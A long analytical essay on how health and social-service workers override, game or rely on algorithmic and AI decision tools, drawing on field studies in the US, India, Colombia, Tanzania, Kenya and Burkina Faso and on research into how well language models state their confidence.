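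Blame can also have the opposite effect. Investigators complained to supervisors about needless visits, and one supervisor closed a report with a score of 13 partly to spare them the work. Allegheny County DHS acknowledges the complaints about pressure and feedback, but replies that human judgement has well-known faults too. It notes that before they had the tool, staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones.

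### A list with nothing to override

Some tools don't give staff a recommendation they could reject. Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues (2023), in *Public Health Calls for/with AI*, studied a charity in Mumbai that sends recorded health messages by phone to more than 240,000 pregnant women and new mothers a year. Many women stop listening, and the charity has too few staff to call them all. A model selects women who are likely to drop out but might stay if someone called them. The researchers did 24 interviews and about 90 hours of observation in 2022.

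Each caller gets a list of women at the start of the week and tries each number up to three times. She does not see why the model selected each woman and has no button for disagreeing. The charity monitors how many of her calls succeed but has no measure of how often callers override the model.

Callers judged their lists by whether anyone answered, and lost motivation when nobody did. "Today, none of my calls are connecting!" one complained. But unanswered calls were poor evidence that the model had chosen badly, because it was meant to find women who were disengaging. The developers compromised by leaving out women who had never answered a call, assuming their numbers no longer worked.

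The callers also learned information the model lacked. Husbands answered about 40% of the calls, often because they carried the family's only phone. Some women had miscarried and were still getting messages about pregnancy, and a caller could stop those messages at once. Callers could not overrule the model, but they could influence it, because the developers planned to feed the results of calls into the next version.

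Whether callers lost anything by having no choice depends on how good the lists were. In an experiment with 23,000 women, an early model raised listening by 30% compared with the usual service. Early results for two newer models showed a smaller advantage over calling women in rotation. If that advantage disappeared, callers could depart from the list with little harm, and they might make a better one using their own knowledge of the women.

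### Good and bad reasons to reject advice

A reason for rejecting a tool's advice is useful to the extent that it applies more often when the advice is wrong than when it is right. The table sorts the common reasons by this test.

| Reason | Example | Does it suggest that the advice is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool lacks a fact | The father whose record raised the score has no contact with the child | Yes, if the fact would change the decision |
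| Nobody can carry out the advice | The clinic does not do the recommended test | Yes for this clinic, though the suspected diagnosis may be right |
| Supplies have run out | The health worker has no amoxicillin | No, but she needs another plan |
| The software is slow | The reply arrives after the patient has left | No |
| There are too many alerts | A clinical officer closes a pop-up unread | No |
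| The tool threatens the worker's standing | She fears that it will replace her | No |
| She remembers a mistake | A model once took a cough syrup for an antibiotic | Only if the new advice is of a similar kind |

Practical obstacles can justify refusing a tool altogether even when its advice is good. Vota (2026) argues in *Community Health Workers Are Right to Distrust Artificial Intelligence Solutions* that many health workers' distrust is rational. A worker in rural Ethiopia who correctly diagnoses pneumonia with an AI assistant but has no amoxicillin cannot treat the child. Health workers are often unpaid, and the software adds data entry and may send their superiors reports on them. These are good reasons for a worker to resent an app and for a health service to buy medicines first, but they do not help her decide whether a particular answer is right. If the app suggests pneumonia and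 she has no amoxicillin, the diagnosis is still a reason to send the child to someone who has it.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarises experiments on algorithm aversion, in which people made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and could use an algorithm's forecasts instead of their own. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes tended to abandon it, even when it was clearly more accurate than human judgement. Dropping a tool after one error holds it to a standard that no forecaster meets, because some students will always do better or worse than anyone expected.

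But later work found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, although experienced forecasters gave it less. Aversion therefore appears mainly among people who have watched a tool fail or who trust their own expertise, and is not a general dislike of machines. Both descriptions fit Allegheny's screeners better than they fit a new health worker with a chatbot. One supervisor in the county saw a score drop from 14 to 7 when she ran the tool again with no apparent change to the record. She had better reason to doubt the tool than the people in the experiments did, because a score that changes for no visible reason suggests a fault that could affect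 other families too.

### When is a high or low override rate a good sign?

We can tell little from an override rate alone about how good the decisions are. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no recommendations and is right in 90 of 100 cases, and two offices each override it ten times. If one office overrides exactly the ten wrong recommendations, it gets all 100 cases right. If the other picks its ten at random, it will typically correct one wrong recommendation and reverse nine correct ones, so it gets 82 cases right.

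The override rate does limit how well staff can be doing. Overriding a yes-or-no recommendation improves on following it only if more than half of the overrides are correct, which follows from Schoeffer and colleagues' counting argument. Allegheny's staff closed 34% of the flagged reports, so they did better than the flag only if investigation was the wrong choice for more than 17% of the flagged families. That is plausible, because 56% of all investigations after the tool's introduction ended without services or a link to an existing case, although a visit that finds nothing may still have been worth making.

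The low override rate in Poland is harder to defend. It would make sense if 99.42% of the profiles were right, but a short interview is unlikely to sort people that well. The clerks also met the people they were profiling, so they had some chance of noticing mistakes. A low rate would be more reassuring for an accurate image reader used by workers who couldn't judge the images themselves, because they would have few good grounds to override it.

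A high override rate is a good sign when staff override wrong recommendations much more often than right ones. Allegheny's software fault allowed a rough check. Staff closed 43% of the reports with a wrong mandatory flag, against 34% of all flagged reports. The difference is in the right direction but modest. Most managers will never have a fault like this to help them identify wrong recommendations, but they can at least read a sample of the reasons staff wrote for their overrides and see whether those reasons include a fact the tool lacked.

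A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. Staff may override less because the tool has improved or because they have stopped objecting. Allegheny's workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they now disagreed with the score less often than before. They had grown used to the tool and had given up hope that their objections would change it.

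## How do workers game the tool?

When workers override the tool, the record shows it, but they can also get the outcome they want without leaving a record. Some enter false or selected information to get the answer they want, and some fill in the tool after they have decided. Others close its warnings without reading them or treat certain patients without opening the tool. Their motives range from winning votes to sparing a patient a wasted journey, and often they are short of time.

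### False and selected answers

The largest documented case involves a simple formula used in Colombia. From 1994, local governments interviewed households in poorer neighbourhoods and turned their answers into a poverty score from 0 to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that when local officials received the formula, a sharp break appeared at that cut-off. From 1998, many more families scored just below it than just above it.

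National household surveys, in which a low score earned nobody any benefits, showed no such break. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the scores on file, so most of the cheating must have been done through false answers. One municipality had supposedly interviewed about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them were recorded with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified.

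Interviewers, data-entry staff and families could all have changed answers, and there were stories of people hiding possessions or borrowing children. But the 45,000 records shared one supervisor, one coordinator and one data-entry person, which suggests an organised effort. The break was also larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. Camacho and Conover therefore focus on local politicians who wanted votes. Frontline staff may have typed the false answers, but the main incentive probably came from these politicians.

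Health workers in Tanzania seem to have entered answers they had not checked so that they could get through a form. The form was in ePOCT+, a tablet app that leads workers through the questions and examinations for a sick child and then suggests a diagnosis and treatment. In *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*, Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2024) sent observers to 225 consultations at nine facilities that had the app. The app required an answer for 12 of 14 major symptoms and signs before workers could move on. Workers used the app throughout in 95% of the consultations, but the observers saw them assess an average of only 46% of the 14.

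Some of the other answers may have been reasonable, because the app accepted an estimated temperature or breathing rate and a recent weight, but many were probably guesses. Workers were probably trying to save time, since tapping "no" takes a second and counting a child's breaths takes a minute. Workers without the app assessed even less (26%), so the compulsory questions helped somewhat.

Unchecked answers also make the results harder to interpret. The researchers judged 82% of antibiotic decisions appropriate with the app and 51% without it, but they compared each decision with the worker's own diagnosis. If that diagnosis is based on a guess, a decision can be counted as appropriate even though it is wrong for the child.

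For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that screened people with diabetes for eye disease. Google's model rejected poor-quality photographs of the eye, which were more than a fifth of the total, according to MIT Technology Review's report on the study. Patients with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses who believed the eye was healthy sometimes retook or edited the photograph. Retaking a blurred photograph is sensible, but an edited one could pass the quality check while still being too poor to show early damage.

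### Filling in the tool afterwards

Burkina Faso has a similar tablet programme for sick children, called IeDA. For *Realistic Evaluation of the Integrated Electronic Diagnosis Approach (IeDA)* (2023), Blanchet, Sanon and colleagues visited clinics and interviewed 154 people, including 92 health workers. They found that some workers saw the child first and filled in the tablet only at the end, so it served only to store records. They do not estimate how many did this. A trial of the programme found that workers used the tablet in 97% of consultations, but that figure does not show whether they used it before or after deciding. Observers in Tanzania saw workers fill in ePOCT+ afterwards in 6 of 225 consultations (3%). The true rate is probably higher, because these workers knew they were being watched.

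The tablets in Burkina Faso were slow and sometimes crashed during consultations. Bessat, Zonon and D'Acremont (2019) interviewed 21 health workers there for *Large-scale implementation of electronic Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (eIMCI)*. One said that when the app, known as REC, slowed down and a crowd was waiting, "we consult and wait for REC to start working again". She still tried to register every child so that none would be missing from the database.

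Workers also had a reason to complete the form late instead of leaving it blank. Supervisors compared facilities on how often they used the tablet, and district officers could look up who had logged in. A worker who filled in a child's form afterwards got the same credit as one who had used the advice, although the advice came too late to help that child.

### Closing warnings unread

Unread warnings are harder to document, because workers close a pop-up with the same click whether or not they have read it. Korom and colleagues therefore could not tell how many of the red alerts that officers at Penda left unresolved had gone unread.

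Officers still seem to have spent time on at least some of the advice. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it, and the difference was larger in visits where the software checked the record more often. If Penda logged how long each pop-up stayed open, it could estimate how many alerts officers closed too quickly to have read.

### Leaving patients out

In the main Tanzanian trial of ePOCT+, staff did not use the app for 24% of the children enrolled at facilities that had it (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2023, *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*). In Rwanda, they did not use it for 30% of children on average (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026, *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*). Dashboards in both countries compared facilities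 on how often they prescribed antibiotics, so a worker who wanted to prescribe one against the app's advice could protect the facility's figures by not using the app for that child.

There is little sign that Tanzanian workers did this. The children treated without the app were similar to those treated with it, except in how they were split between small dispensaries and larger health centres. Some staff may simply have skipped the app because they had to enter the same information into it, an electronic patient record and a paper log.

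Selective use also cannot explain most of the trial's result. Among first visits handled with the app, 23% ended with an antibiotic, compared with 70% under usual care. If every child left out of the app had received an antibiotic, the rate would have been 42%. In the trial's analysis, a similar worst-case assumption shrank the adjusted reduction from 46 to 34 percentage points. In Rwanda, the reduction shrank from 46 to 37 points when the analysis included children treated without the app.

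Staff could also have prescribed antibiotics without recording them, since both trials relied on what clinicians entered. The observers in Tanzania saw workers prescribe antibiotics in 37% of consultations at facilities with the app, well above the recorded 23%, and in 76% at facilities without it, compared with 70% in the records. Some of the difference may be under-reporting, but the observers watched only consultations with children under five, at fewer than half of the facilities, for about ten weeks. Even by their count, workers prescribed antibiotics far less often at facilities with the app, so unrecorded prescriptions cannot account for most of the drop.

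### Whom does a workaround help?

The Thai nurses edited a photograph to save a patient the cost of another trip, and gained little themselves. The Colombian politicians wanted votes, but their cheating may still have helped some poor families who had narrowly missed the cut-off. Camacho and Conover point out that helping such families would have improved welfare. Any families who were not in need used up money that could have gone to poorer people.

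A worker who means to protect a patient can also be wrong about the rule. In Burkina Faso, the app told workers to refer any baby under two months with a temperature of 37.5°C or more. Some thought they could treat many of these babies themselves, which gave them a reason to enter 37.4°C. The interviews record their disagreement but no false temperatures. The rule exists because a young baby with a slight fever may have a severe infection, which a health worker with two years' training may be unable to rule out.

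About half of the workers Bessat and colleagues interviewed sometimes gave an antibiotic the app had not recommended. They wanted to calm a cough or guard against a serious illness, and some feared disappointing a mother who had travelled to the clinic for medicine. But only 5 of the 21 correctly answered that antibiotics do not work against viruses. The Kenyan officer who ordered injections for a vomiting patient had a much better case for overriding the tool, because she could name the fact that made its advice unsuitable.

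The workers in Burkina Faso could add the antibiotic in a free-text field at the end, so they did not have to invent a symptom to justify it. This open override left the rest of the record accurate. Entering a false temperature does more damage, even when the worker is right about the patient, because it hides the disagreement from the people who could change the rule. But workers will avoid an open override if it isn't easy to use, as workers in Nigeria seem to have done with the error reports.

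Colombia responded to the cheating by introducing a new questionnaire in 2003 and keeping the new formula secret. Secrecy makes it harder to work out which answers to change, but it also makes it harder for honest staff to notice a mistaken score, as Allegheny's screeners found when they had to guess how their tool worked.

### Did Penda's officers learn medicine or learn what to write?

At Penda, the share of visits in which at least one first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool. Among officers without it, whose notes the software checked silently, the share stayed between 45% and 50%. A change in the season or the patients would probably have affected both groups, so the tool or the coaching that came with it likely caused the drop.

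Korom and colleagues conclude that officers had learned to avoid common mistakes. First checks of the treatment plan, made before the officer had received any advice on it, came back red 10 to 15 percentage points less often. Earlier alerts in the same visit might explain that drop, but they can't explain why first checks of the patient's history also improved, since those come at the start of the visit.

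Officers may instead have learned to write notes that did not trigger alerts. Penda ranked them on alerts left unresolved, so a visit that never triggered a red alert could not count against them. The patient's history is also the easiest part of the record to improve just by typing more, so the fall in history alerts fits this explanation just as well. An officer who records an examination she skipped is gaming the tool, but one who starts to record an examination she always did is honestly improving her notes.

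Physicians who graded the notes found fewer errors among officers with the tool, but we would expect this whether the officers gave better care or only wrote notes that cleared the alerts. Suppose an officer writes "no neck stiffness" for a feverish child whose neck she never examined. The alert may disappear, and the physician will give her credit for the examination, because both the model and the physician have only her note.

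Korom and colleagues also had language models grade the visits. GPT-4.1's grades showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' grades, and a 47% reduction in history-taking errors, compared with 32%. They acknowledge that the larger reductions may be an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. Notes written to score well with one model may also score well with another. But the models may instead have graded more consistently than the physicians, who often disagreed with one another, and random disagreement makes a real difference look smaller.

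Several kinds of evidence from outside the notes could separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | If officers learned to give better care | If they learned to satisfy the model |
|---|---|---|
| An observer compares the visit with the note | Officers carry out the examinations they record | Notes include examinations that did not happen |
| Actors describe the same illness to officers with and without the tool | Officers with the tool ask better questions and choose better treatment | Care is similar, but the notes are fuller |
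| The pharmacy's record of medicines handed out | Patients receive fewer unsuitable medicines | Patients receive the same medicines, with better written reasons |
| Someone measures temperature and pulse again | The new readings match the recorded ones | Recorded values are normal more often than the new readings |

Observing visits would be the most direct test, and the Tanzanian study shows that it can reveal a large gap between what officers record on the form and what they do. But officers may behave better while someone is watching, so unannounced visits by actors posing as patients would be more convincing. Switching off the alerts would be less informative, because officers could keep their habits in filling out the form as well as their medical habits.

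The evidence suggests some of both. Treatment alerts depend partly on which drugs an officer orders, and dropping a drug is a real change in care. But in the later randomised trial, officers with the tool wrote treatment plans that were rated much higher than the control group's, yet they prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients almost as often. This suggests that the higher ratings did not come mainly from better prescribing, although the control group's earlier use of the tool may have narrowed the gap.

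## Which ways of showing uncertainty help?

Penda's officers may have learned to avoid red alerts partly by writing fuller notes. Whether that put patients at risk depends on how well the colours matched real mistakes. Any confidence signal, such as a percentage, a colour or the words "I'm not sure", helps a worker who cannot check the answer only if it separates right advice from wrong, she understands it as its designers meant it, and it points her to something she can do.

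### Calibrated on average, wrong for one group

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. Even calibrated confidence may not help anyone decide which answers to doubt. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that states the same confidence for every answer. If it always states 80% and is right in 80 of 100 cases, it is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't distinguish the 20 wrong answers from the 80 right ones. Another model might state 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one. It would be badly calibrated, but anyone who knew the pattern could pick out all its mistakes.

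Calibration is also an average, so stated confidence can be accurate overall but badly wrong for one group. Suppose a chatbot marks 1,000 of its answers "80% sure".

| Language of the question | Answers marked "80% sure" | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| Swahili | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| Somali | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

In a test on all 1,000 answers, the chatbot would appear perfectly calibrated. But a worker who asks in Somali and is right 60% of the time on her own would do better to ignore it, even though its stated confidence suggests she should follow it. The same can happen in a district with unusual diseases, or with one disease that the model handles badly. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which medical models became less well calibrated when the cases differed from those used to develop them.

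*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence can stay high when its accuracy drops. In most of the test conditions, the model got every case right and stated a confidence of 75% to 85%, which was slightly too low. When signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression conflicted, it got only four of nine cases right, but its stated confidence still averaged 73%. Nine cases are too few to estimate the error rate, but they show that good average results can hide the cases in which a worker most needs a warning.

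### What does a green tick mean?

In the Penda study, Korom and colleagues compared the physicians' grades with the last colour the software gave each part of the record. The table shows how often the physicians found a clinically meaningful error. It includes visits to clinicians who could not see the colours.

| Part of the visit | Errors when left in red | Errors when left in yellow | Errors when left in green |
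|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

A diagnosis still marked red at the end of a visit was more than twice as likely to contain an error as one marked green. The colours were therefore informative for diagnosis, but they were not informative for tests. The error rate for red is uncertain because few visits ended with a red alert about tests, but the rates for yellow and green are more precise and almost the same. A green tick beside an officer's choice of tests is therefore no evidence that she chose correctly.

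Taking green to mean "correct" would be a more dangerous mistake. Green means that the model flagged no problems in what she typed. Physicians still found errors in a fifth of the green diagnoses and a third of the green treatment plans. A green treatment plan was about as likely to contain an error as a yellow diagnosis, so the same colour indicates different risks in different parts of the record.

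Most of the treatment errors were in plans that ended in yellow. Korom and colleagues do not give the number of visits behind each percentage, but the confidence intervals imply that nearly two-thirds of the treatment plans ended in yellow and that these plans contained a similar share of the errors. Plans that ended in red contained about a quarter of the errors, and those that ended in green about a tenth. An officer who resolved every red alert but never opened a yellow one would therefore leave most of the errors in place.

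The colours work this way partly because they do not measure confidence. Red covers problems that are either likely or serious, so an unlikely but dangerous mistake can get the same colour as a probable but milder one. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) describes a tool for reading lung images with a similar red, yellow and green field. People thought the colours were clear enough for deciding which patient to see first, but not for supporting a diagnosis.

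The physicians' grades are also an imperfect standard, because two physicians often disagreed about the same visit. Some of the errors under green may therefore be one physician's opinion, and the colours may work better than the table suggests. Even so, Penda could make the tick safer by wording it as "no problem found in this note" and removing it from tests.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

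The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) told 15 models to answer multiple-choice questions and give the chance that each answer was right, from 0 to 100. This method works with any model. Developers can also read the probability that a model assigns to the words of its answer, but many commercial providers do not reveal it. A third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, but this costs more and takes longer.

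The confidence that language models state tends to be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions in English. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. Their confidence was too low on easy questions and much too high on hard ones. For guesses of a person's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence was 34%, but the guesses had only a 10% chance of being right.

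The quality of the stated probabilities also varies greatly between models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% each time scores 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than the random guesser, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

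Smaller models generally did worse than larger ones from the same company. This is a problem for health programmes that choose a small model because it is cheap, fast or can run offline. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) produce near-maximum confidence ratings more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong.

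Large models can still be overconfident when answering medical questions. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 1,373 medical examination questions. It answered 82.7% correctly, but its stated confidence averaged 97.3%. The next table separates its highest-confidence answers from the rest.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right |
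|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 1,280 | 1,100 | 86% |
| Below 90% | 93 | 36 | 39% |

Answers with a stated confidence between 80% and 90% were right only 41% of the time. A worker who took "85% sure" at face value would follow advice that was more likely wrong than right. If someone told her to treat anything below 90% as a warning, the number would become useful, but she would still get no warning for 180 of the model's 237 mistakes, which had a stated confidence of at least 90%.

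The same study tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that chooses from a fixed list of answers and gives each a probability. Jev's probabilities were better calibrated than the other model's, and it gave only 14% of its wrong answers a probability of 90% or more. But on the half of the answers each model was most confident about, both were right about 94% of the time. Calibrated probabilities are easier for a worker to interpret correctly, but in this study they were no more useful for choosing which answers to accept.

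AI models that read images can have the opposite fault, giving confidence ratings that hardly vary. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), each model gave its first diagnosis a confidence rating out of five. The rating was nearly the same every time, even for photographs that left dermatologists unsure. A clinic that referred patients only when the model reported low confidence would miss those cases.

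Developers may be able to improve the confidence numbers that models state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models have a fairly accurate internal estimate of whether they are right, but their stated confidence does not reflect it. Adjusting the stated number to match the internal estimate made it much better calibrated. This adjustment requires access to the model's inner workings, which a clinic renting a commercial model does not have.

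### Do people use percentages well?

Even a good certainty score helps only if it changes decisions that would otherwise be wrong. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) showed 208 online volunteers an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Each verdict came with a percentage for the AI's certainty and two documents they could open. The volunteers could use the verdict or do more research. They used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones.

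The percentage cannot explain this gap, because the researchers chose the claims so that high certainty was as common among wrong verdicts as among right ones. The volunteers probably recognised wrong verdicts from the documents, which a worker without the necessary knowledge or time could not do. The percentage still affected which verdicts the volunteers used, even though it was no guide to accuracy. They used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty.

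Some volunteers may also have misunderstood the percentage. The AI labelled the windmill claim false "with 31% certainty", which on a true-or-false question should mean that the claim is probably true. The figure was below 50% in every low-certainty case, and volunteers still used nearly half of those verdicts.

Explaining the uncertainty in words made little difference. Volunteers who read why the model was more or less certain used 71% of the right verdicts and 32% of the wrong ones. Those who saw only the percentage used 73% and 36%. These differences could easily be due to chance. Some volunteers found the explanations contradictory and confusing.

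### Hedges, warnings and frequencies

Hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but...", are a shorter verbal signal. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which hedges reduced reliance on wrong answers. A developer can produce them by asking the model to express doubt or by assigning a set phrase to each range of confidence. Either way, errors in the underlying judgement of confidence carry over into the hedge.

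*From Answers to Arguments* (2026) compared the confidence labels a diagnostic model gave after two kinds of training. After conventional training, the model was about equally accurate whether it labelled its confidence low, medium or high. After a different kind of training, its accuracy rose with each level and reached 82% for "high". The share of all answers that were wrong but labelled "high" fell from 17.4% to 3.1%. The test used only 50 cases, run five times each. A worker would have seen the same three labels from both versions and could not have known which version to believe.

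General warnings such as "AI can make mistakes" cannot help workers tell right advice from wrong, because they apply equally to every answer. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared a standard disclaimer with fuller information about the risks of using language models for health questions. The fuller information reduced trust among their 500 online volunteers by nearly half a standard deviation, and by more when it was specifically about health. But it did not make them more confident about when to rely on a model, and the study did not measure whether they followed right or wrong advice. If a similar warning made a frontline worker less likely to follow both right and wrong advice from a tool that was more accurate than she was, her decisions would get worse.

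Natural frequencies express the risk as a count, such as "wrong in 2 of 10 cases like this". To get the count, someone has to check past answers against what turned out to be right, so it does not depend on the model's estimate of its own accuracy. The count also states which cases it covers. If the chatbot in the example above showed Somali-speaking workers "wrong in 9 of 20 answers in Somali", they would know that the overall 80% did not apply to them.

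Counts can be misleading when the audit is small. Two errors in 10 cases are consistent with a true error rate of about 6% to 51%, while 20 in 100 narrow the range to about 13% to 29%. A count also gives the same warning for every case in its group, so it cannot show which answers are wrong. Warren and colleagues did not compare frequencies with percentages, so their experiment cannot show which would work better for a health worker.

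### Short lists of possible answers

A tool can also show uncertainty by listing several answers. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding how long the list should be. Developers collect cases with known answers and record how much probability the model gave to the right answer in each. They then find the probability cut-off that would have kept the right answer on the list in, say, 90% of these cases. For a new patient, the tool lists every answer above the cut-off.

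*Mind the Gap* (2025) shows how this works with a language model that answers the same question many times. If 90% of its replies choose B, 5% choose A and 5% choose C, a cut-off of 35% leaves only B on the list. If 50% choose B and 40% choose D, the list contains both. A longer list therefore signals more doubt. Lists also get longer when they are required to have a higher chance of including the right answer. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) points out that requiring a 100% chance would put every possible answer on the list.

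*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such lists on 450 online volunteers. Some identified objects in photographs shown for a fifth of a second, some named the emotion in online comments, and others classified names in sentences. They got either no help, a list that always had three answers, or a conformal list of varying length. The two kinds of list were equally likely to contain the right answer. People with the conformal lists were more accurate than those with the fixed lists in all three tasks. In the emotion task, they scored 59.1% against 55.4%.

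But the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time in that task. In two of the three tasks, its first choice was more accurate than the people who used the lists. The researchers did not show people which answer the model ranked first, so those who could not tell the listed answers apart had no way to identify its best guess.

The volunteers chose an answer from the conformal list 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the task. This was close to how often the list contained the right answer. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying the list's length may help people see when to trust it. However, the two rates could match even if people sometimes rejected lists that contained the right answer and chose from lists that didn't.

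Lists do not always beat a single answer. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) compared the two in a large online experiment. On easy images, people given conformal lists were no more accurate than people given the model's top answer, and were sometimes less accurate. On images unlike those the model had learned from, the lists had some advantage, especially when short.

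*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that the best way to use a list of possible answers is not well defined, because the list does not show how likely each answer is. In a clinic, a health worker may still be able to decide what to do by considering how each listed illness is treated. If the list is "malaria or pneumonia", she can do a malaria test and count the child's breaths. If it is "a cold or severe pneumonia", she has a reason to refer the child even if the cold is more likely. A list of six illnesses is little more useful to her than a refusal to answer.

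The 90% guarantee is also only an average over all cases. The lists can miss the right answer more often for one group of patients, as with the Somali questions, and Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold for the hard cases that get long lists. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) adds that the guarantee may encourage clinicians to set the cut-off with too few cases. Clinics that rarely test their patients would struggle to collect enough confirmed diagnoses.

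### When the tool declines to answer

A refusal takes no arithmetic to understand, and it removes the risk that the worker will follow a wrong answer. ASHABot declined to answer one in five questions in its pilot. Whether that was the right share depends on how many of the declined questions it would have answered correctly, and on whether the ASHA could get help elsewhere.

Developers can make a tool decline to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold or when its library contains nothing relevant. They can also instruct a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, but models are bad at this. In Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's test, GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for 14 of the 162 questions (8.6%) where that was the correct choice. In a separate test with research abstracts, it chose "maybe" for about a quarter of the questions where that was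 the correct answer.

Models also decline to answer for reasons other than uncertainty. In *ConfidenceBench*, most refusals on one type of question came from models that would not quote copyrighted books. A health worker who sees only "I can't help with that" does not know whether the question is too difficult, the subject is forbidden or the software has failed. She needs to know the reason and what to do next.

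Sometimes the tool could instead ask the health worker for a missing fact. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) describes a method that makes a model judge whether it has enough information before it answers. The model's confidence is the probability that it would choose to answer rather than ask for more. The method improved calibration for all four models tested, including on two sets of clinical cases. If the tool asked, for example, "How many breaths does the child take in a minute?", the health worker could count them on the spot, though she might guess the number, as some Tanzanian workers probably did.

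### How would an ASHA read these signals?

The volunteers in these experiments were very different from ASHAs. Warren and colleagues' volunteers were native English speakers from rich countries, and more than half had a university degree. Cresswell and colleagues also recruited fluent English speakers. By contrast, the 35 community health workers in Okolo and colleagues' jaundice study worked in rural Uttar Pradesh, and 28 had no education beyond high school. They used a Hindi prototype to photograph a yellow doll and receive a diagnosis.

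Many of the workers saw the app's diagnosis as certain. They compared the app to a thermometer, and one said that "a machine can never be wrong". When the diagnosis conflicted with what they expected, they doubted their own knowledge. A worker who thinks this way may take "70% sure" as a measurement of the illness, the way a thermometer measures a fever.

Some workers also misread a display's colours or the order of its pictures. Staff at a local partner organisation warned that red would suggest danger, so the researchers replaced it. In one display, yellow boxes marked the parts of the picture that counted most towards the diagnosis, and green boxes those that counted least. One worker thought that yellow showed infected body parts and green showed healthy ones. The same display arranged three pictures, labelled with different severities, in order of the model's confidence. Some workers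 thought the pictures showed one baby whose jaundice was getting worse. Workers could also misread a list of possible diagnoses as the stages of an illness.

Okolo and colleagues studied explanations, so they did not measure how often a plain percentage or hedge led workers to follow right and wrong advice. The online results are therefore the best available evidence on some formats, but some of them apply to health workers better than others. Warren and colleagues' volunteers could check the documents, so the 38-point gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice is probably larger than a health worker would achieve. Their response to an uninformative percentage is more likely to apply, because a worker with no other information has even less reason to resist it.

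Warnings may affect health workers differently from Zhou and colleagues' volunteers. Among the volunteers, those who knew less about AI lost more trust after reading about its risks, but became no surer when to rely on it. For health workers who start out believing that machines are infallible, the same warning might correct that belief or lead them to reject AI advice altogether.

All of these studies showed the signal on a screen. An ASHA who listens to a chatbot's reply cannot see a colour, and she may miss a hedge spoken in the first second of a long message. A programme could cheaply test whether a spoken signal helps by playing workers past answers, half of them wrong, with and without the signal, and counting how many right and wrong answers they would follow each time.

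## Which screen designs reduce blind following without causing rejection?

A confidence signal can warn a worker that an answer may be wrong, but it does not help her find out whether it is. Designers have tried to help by adding explanations and by changing when and how the advice appears.

### Explanations help when they make checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had online participants solve mazes with an AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI picked the right one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the line could find the mistake.

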